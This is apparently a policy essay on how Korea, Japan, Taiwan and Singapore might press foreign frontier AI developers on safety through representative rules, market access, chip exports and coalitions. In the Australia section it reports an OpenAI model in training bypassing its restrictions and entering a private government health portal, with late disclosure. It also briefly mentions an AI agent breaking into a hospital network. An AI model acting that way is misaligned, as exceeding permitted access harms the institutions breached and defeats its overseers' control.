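California can make OpenAI publish its safety plans because OpenAI is based there. Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore host none of the leading developers. As *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, such countries cannot regulate a frontier model where it is built, but their markets, regional influence or rules give them some say over how it is used. The four governments can offer or refuse two things American developers want: customers and parts for AI chips.

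### Korea's rule on local representatives

Korea's AI Basic Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. To give MSIT someone to deal with, Article 36 requires large foreign AI companies without an address or office in Korea to name a representative there. A company must do so if it meets any one of four tests, according to the International Trade Administration and the lawyer Lee Soo-kyung (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*:

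- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the year;
- a past fine for disobeying an MSIT order to stop or correct a violation.

The representative files a frontier developer's safety documents under Article 32, asks MSIT whether a system counts as high-impact AI, and helps keep the paperwork for high-impact systems accurate. If the representative breaks the law while doing this, the company is liable.

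Naming a representative is about the easiest duty in the act. Yet Lee Na-yeon reported on 7 August 2026, more than six months after the act took effect, that only Anthropic had finished the process. Google still had to add to its application, and OpenAI had not completed one. MSIT planned to meet the foreign companies before the end of the year to ask about the delay and urge them to register.

People in the industry told Lee Na-yeon that the companies already talked to the ministry regularly and saw no urgency. Some companies may also have been waiting for an amendment, proposed in May, that would make them give their Korean subsidiary priority when choosing a representative and keep a permanent contact. The companies might also dispute whether the rule covers them, because its text mentions only companies without an office in Korea. MSIT thinks a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary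 still needs a representative if its head office runs the service.

The fine for not naming a representative is 20 million won (about $13,500), however often the company breaks the rule. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, that is 0.002 percent of annual revenue. MSIT is not generally imposing fines yet.

Korea's data protection agency has had similar trouble. Before a stricter rule took effect in October 2025, it found that 16 foreign companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had named law firms or other outside companies as their representatives in Korea, although they had subsidiaries there. A law firm can forward documents, but it is unlikely to know why an AI agent broke into a hospital's network.

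### Australia's plan

Australia, another middle power, wants much more from foreign developers. In June 2026 an OpenAI model that was still in training bypassed its restrictions and entered a private section of a government health statistics portal. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

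On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a law that would cover every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Companies would have to let independent evaluators test their models, protect the models throughout development and use, report incidents quickly, and publish their safety frameworks, as White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

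A new regulator could impose "significant" penalties. It would work with Australia's AI safety institute, which has begun testing frontier systems, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that one recommendation was to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

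Korea's Article 32 lets developers assess themselves and gives enforcement to a ministry that promotes AI. Australia plans outside evaluation and a dedicated regulator. This is easier for Australia because it has no frontier developer of its own, so the costs would fall on foreign companies. But its government also wants AI investment, and OpenAI is helping to build a large data centre near Sydney. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes that officials present the duties partly as a way to attract investors.

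The government has set no date for the bill, and Kim Dong-won reports that it still has to decide which companies the duties will cover and when they will start. To prevent a breach like the one in June, the law would have to reach beyond products sold in Australia, because the model was still in training. Australia could punish OpenAI for reporting late because OpenAI does business there, but it would have little power over a developer with no Australian customers.

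### What losing a market would cost

A government can press a foreign developer for more than paperwork by threatening to bar it from the country's market. Lee Na-yeon reported that when Anthropic opened its Seoul office in June 2026, the company said Koreans used its Claude models about 3.5 times as much per person as the world average. Korea has about 0.6 percent of the world's people, so it may account for roughly 2 percent of Claude's use. Its share of Anthropic's income could be higher, since Korean companies can pay more than most.

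Suppose, as in the earlier example about government contracts, that delaying a new model by a month costs a developer 5 percent of its annual revenue. The developer would rather lose a market worth 2 percent of that revenue for a year than accept the delay. Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore together have about 2.5 percent of the world's population. If people in all four used AI as much as Koreans do, they would account for almost 9 percent of use, and the developer might take seriously a joint threat to shut it out for a year.

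Korea would not need partners to get a developer to do something cheaper, such as giving an outside institute early access to a model. If the testing causes no delay, this costs the developer far less than 2 percent of its revenue.

Shutting out a developer would also hurt the country that did it. Naver has given Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to its whole engineering organisation, and LG CNS and Samsung SDS also use Claude. If MSIT blocked Anthropic, it would take tools away from the companies it most wants to help.

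Jin Kwang-seong of AI Post reported in December 2026 that the British government had declined to write its own AI law because it expected that the only result would be losing access to the most advanced AI. The European Union's experience suggests that this fear is exaggerated. The EU's rules for general-purpose models were already in force when Anthropic offered it access to Mythos, the company's most powerful model, in early June 2026. The EU lost that access days later because of an American order, not its own rules, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But the EU is a far larger market than Britain or Korea.

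### Chips, memory and materials

Three of the four economies have companies that the AI industry could not quickly replace. Frontier developers could manage without Korean customers much more easily than without Korean memory chips.

| Economy | What it supplies | Share of the world market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | Chips made to other companies' designs | TSMC had about 71 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and makes nearly all the leading AI processors |
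| Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors | SK hynix and Samsung had about four-fifths in 2025, with SK hynix alone above half |
| Japan | Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, and the machines that apply it | Japanese companies have about 90 percent of each |

Singapore makes about a tenth of the world's chips, but mostly older types in foreign-owned factories.

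These governments already limit some exports for security reasons. In July 2023, Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, after the United States pressed it to help slow China's chip industry. Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in June 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that keeping such controls would let the countries that impose them use the chip supply for other purposes later, which could include safety.

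Taiwan could make it a condition of export licences that AI chips go only to data centres whose frontier developers admit outside testers and report incidents. But TSMC sells most AI processors to designers such as Nvidia, which sell them to the server makers and cloud companies that supply the developers. Each buyer would have to put the same condition in its own contracts. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips were and who was using them, or a developer that refused could rent them through someone else.

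Enforcing this would be expensive for the supplier. TSMC's revenue was about $122 billion in 2025, and its figures suggest that a little under a fifth came from AI processors. If the share was 18 percent, halting those shipments would have cost it about $1.8 billion a month, and would cost more now that sales have grown. Chips made up about 24 percent of Korea's exports in 2025. SK hynix also belongs to the same group as SK Telecom, one of the three teams in MSIT's model competition. A government that would hesitate to restrain a promising AI developer would hesitate even more to cut the sales of companies that support much of its economy.

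The threat would also work slowly. A developer could keep training with the chips it already has, so a cutoff by Taiwan would mainly affect models trained in later years. The United States could retaliate by withholding the American chipmaking machines and design software that TSMC and SK hynix depend on.

When a country restricts exports to apply pressure, its customers may look for other suppliers, as Korea did after Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials in 2019 during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korean factories kept running, and by 2021 Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the three materials, had fallen by about 80 percent from their 2018 level. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. In September 2025, Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa during a diplomatic dispute but suspended them within days.

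A supplier is more likely to win concessions when making a deal than when threatening to break one. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK to supply memory for its Stargate data centres, and Altman met President Lee in Seoul. Lee could have asked for Korea's safety institute to get early access to OpenAI's models as part of the deal. OpenAI would have had good reason to agree, because its main alternative supplier, the American company Micron, could not have replaced both Korean companies.

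### Proposals for acting together

A coalition would make it harder for a developer to abandon one strict country, or for Washington to punish that country. The least demanding idea is pooled testing, which would build on the joint exercises that safety institutes already run. If ten countries agreed that one institute would test each new model for all of them, the developer would deal with one tester instead of ten. In return, the countries could agree that if a developer refused any one of them, all ten would exclude the model from government contracts.

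Chatham House wanted governments to build on the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI so that middle powers could work together to develop AI with limited resources and prepare for a common crisis. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, published at the National University of Singapore, offers a more ambitious idea modelled on CERN. At CERN, the European physics laboratory, many countries share the cost and control of equipment that none would build alone.

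A shared AI laboratory would give its members engineers who understand frontier models, without each country having to fund its own leading AI company. Unlike at CERN, where physicists publish their results, the members would have to agree on who could use a powerful model and who had to keep it secret. The laboratory would also only add another frontier developer unless its members bound it to stricter rules than its competitors follow.

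*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar project, also modelled on nuclear treaties, but with the United States in charge. An international agency would check each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. Taiwan, Korea and Japan would be essential to this scheme because of their role in making those chips. But it would restrain the leading developers only if the United States let the agency judge American rules.

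The strictest proposals aim to prevent superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the American research group MIRI, would start with the United States and China. Its draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring above 10²². It would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an executive council, initially made up of only those two countries, would decide unanimously. The ban's limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which Korea imposes safety duties. A Korean team with 753 B200 chips could cross the ban's limit in 17 days, so Korea would have to end its model competition or shrink it drastically.

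*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a way to reach a similar ban without waiting for the superpowers. Members of the agreement would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside it and stop buying AI services from them. If a country's research became more dangerous, members would impose sanctions, then embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. They would take each step together, so that a superpower could not easily retaliate against just one of them. In the most extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right to self-defense.

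The agreement would take effect only once its signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population, so that the first members would not have to act alone. Japan, Korea, Taiwan and Singapore have between 6 and 7 percent of output. Adding the European Union would bring the total to about 24 percent, which meets the first condition. But the group would have only about 8 percent of the world's population, so it would also need India or several other large countries.

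The main objection is that a superpower might accept almost any economic loss to build superintelligence first. The proposal concedes that sanctions may fail once leaders believe it is close. Its supporters can reply that sanctions might still slow the work, and that this is a reason to start early. The four governments have a more immediate problem, because they would be threatening the United States, which helps protect them from China and North Korea.

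Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore could use a starting threshold for a smaller promise. Each government could pledge to require outside tests of AI models before release once countries with a fifth of the world's economic output had made the same pledge. The four and the EU together would meet that threshold. This would also answer much of the follower's objection to slowing down first, since no country would have to act alone.

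### How Korea lost access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. On 2 June it expanded this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 organisations in 15 countries, reportedly including the Korea Internet & Security Agency, Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom.

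Ten days later the American government cut them off. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it received the order on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the latter a version for general use with stronger safeguards. To comply, Anthropic shut both models down for every customer.

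An American official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have got round Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. Anthropic replied that the government had shown it only a narrow method that revealed minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

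Lee Na-yeon reports that the Korean organisations had received access but lost it before they could make much use of it. Anthropic opened its Seoul office five days after the order. Its co-founder Tom Brown missed the opening because the company had sent him to Washington to negotiate.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, all of them American according to Chatham House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Access to Mythos 5 stayed selective, and Anthropic worked with the government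 on extending it to foreign partners.

The American government took a frontier model away from every user in the world in one evening, which no middle power can do. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* calls export controls a blunt tool for this. They also hinder safety work, because a ban on foreign access covers foreign safety institutes. Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Despite MSIT's agreement with Anthropic, a Korean tester may need permission from Washington as well as from the company.

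President Lee Jae-myung discussed the episode at a government meeting on 16 July. He compared Korea's position to having a front door guarded by someone else, who could throw it open and leave when annoyed. Seo reported that Lee told officials to prepare on the assumption that Korea would lose access to Mythos.

Lee also wanted "horizontal" cooperation with other middle powers, so that they would not depend on American or Chinese systems. Bae Kyung-hoon cited Naver, which had worked with the Saudi government on an Arabic language model. Lee hoped that a multilingual version of AI for All, Korea's free public service, could attract other countries. The government wants that service to give every Korean a personal AI agent from 2027.

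This plan would give smaller countries another supplier, but so far it covers services and languages rather than safety. A country that replaced an American agent with a Korean one would still depend on a foreign developer. Korea could improve the offer by letting its partners' institutes test AI for All and publish the results. It would then have a stronger case for asking American companies to allow the same.

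### What Washington can threaten

The United States also puts pressure on these governments over the rules they write. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American companies, and to limit their access to American chips. Korea has to take this seriously because it needs those chips to train its own models.

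In a joint statement with the United States that November, Korea promised that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in its rules for digital services. The statement mentioned network fees and online platforms but not AI safety. Korea had also agreed to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, and Japan had promised $550 billion. In January 2026 Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korean goods again because Korea's parliament had not yet approved the deal.

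A safety law that treats all developers alike should not break Korea's promise. But Korea's own leading developers are far below the compute threshold, so American companies could complain that Article 32 in practice applies only to foreigners. The lower threshold that the National Human Rights Commission recommended would therefore also make the law easier to defend in Washington. The duty to name a representative is harder to defend as equal treatment because it applies only to foreign companies, though it requires very little of them.

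The four also rely on American military support. The United States has defence treaties with Korea and Japan, and stations about 28,500 troops in Korea and about 55,000 in Japan. Taiwan has no such treaty but buys most of its weapons from the United States. Singapore is not a treaty ally either, but it buys American fighter aircraft and hosts American warships. In a dispute over AI, officials in Seoul or Taipei would have this support in mind even if the American president did not mention it.

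Newer agreements tie technology to these alliances. In October 2025 the United States signed memoranda with Japan and Korea to cooperate on AI exports and "pro-innovation" AI policy. Two months later Japan, Korea and Singapore joined Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on secure supply chains for AI, and Taiwan took part without signing. These agreements do not prevent a government from regulating frontier AI, but they commit it to helping the American industry grow. A government that threatened to withhold chips over safety would be using the supply chain against the partner it had promised to support.

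The same agreements could help with smaller requests. The United States wants reliable suppliers, so Korea and Japan could ask it in return to exempt their safety institutes from any future export order. The United States would give up little, and the institutes could keep testing when a model had alarmed the American government.

Washington could also divide the middle powers by offering some of them better access. A government with better access would have more to lose by joining a coalition that made demands of American developers. At the G7 summit in June 2026, governments discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" the most advanced AI. Chatham House warned that this would increase other countries' fears of falling behind. Among Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore, only Japan belongs to the G7.

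### Whether sovereign AI adds bargaining power

The best argument for sovereign AI is that a country cannot credibly threaten to do without a foreign model if it has no alternative. Suppose Korea gets 100 units of benefit from the best foreign models. If a Korean model could provide 80 of those units, Korea would lose only 20 by giving up the foreign ones. A foreign developer would then have more reason to believe that Korea might exclude it for refusing a safety test. Korea would also have engineers who could judge the test results.

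Ha Jung-woo told Choi and Ahn that gaps in access to AI would become gaps in almost every industry. He thought people content to use foreign open models, which anyone can download, would see no need for a Korean frontier model. Such models weaken the bargaining argument because they already give Korea a fallback, but Korea cannot count on foreign companies to keep releasing their best models openly. A country with its own frontier developer could also regulate a model while the company was still building it, which no middle power can do now.

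However, every new frontier developer is one more place from which a dangerous model can escape or be stolen. Each one also makes a limit on AI harder to negotiate, because another government has an investment to protect. Korea could not recall a model that it had released openly. If AI for All became a successful export, Korea would also have a commercial reason to resist the rules it now asks others to follow.

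The bargaining argument does not require Korea to reach the frontier. Most of the loss from doing without foreign AI would come from everyday work in offices, banks and hospitals, which a model about a year behind could largely do. In the example, a Korean model 80 percent as useful as the foreign one cuts the loss by 80. Raising it to 95 percent would cut the loss by only another 15, and might add the abilities that make frontier models dangerous, such as skilled hacking.

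Cybersecurity is the hardest case for this compromise. An older model may miss weaknesses that an attacker with a newer one can find, which is why Lee wanted Korea to prepare for losing access to Mythos. Korea is already planning a specialised security model. It could restrict that model to vetted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos, instead of making its general models as powerful as possible.

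A strong bargaining position helps safety only if the government uses it to seek safety measures. In public, Lee, Bae and Ha have justified Korean models mainly by the need for access, industrial strength and independence. They could pursue all three aims without asking a foreign developer for a safety test, and a government that achieved them might see no reason to ask for anything more.
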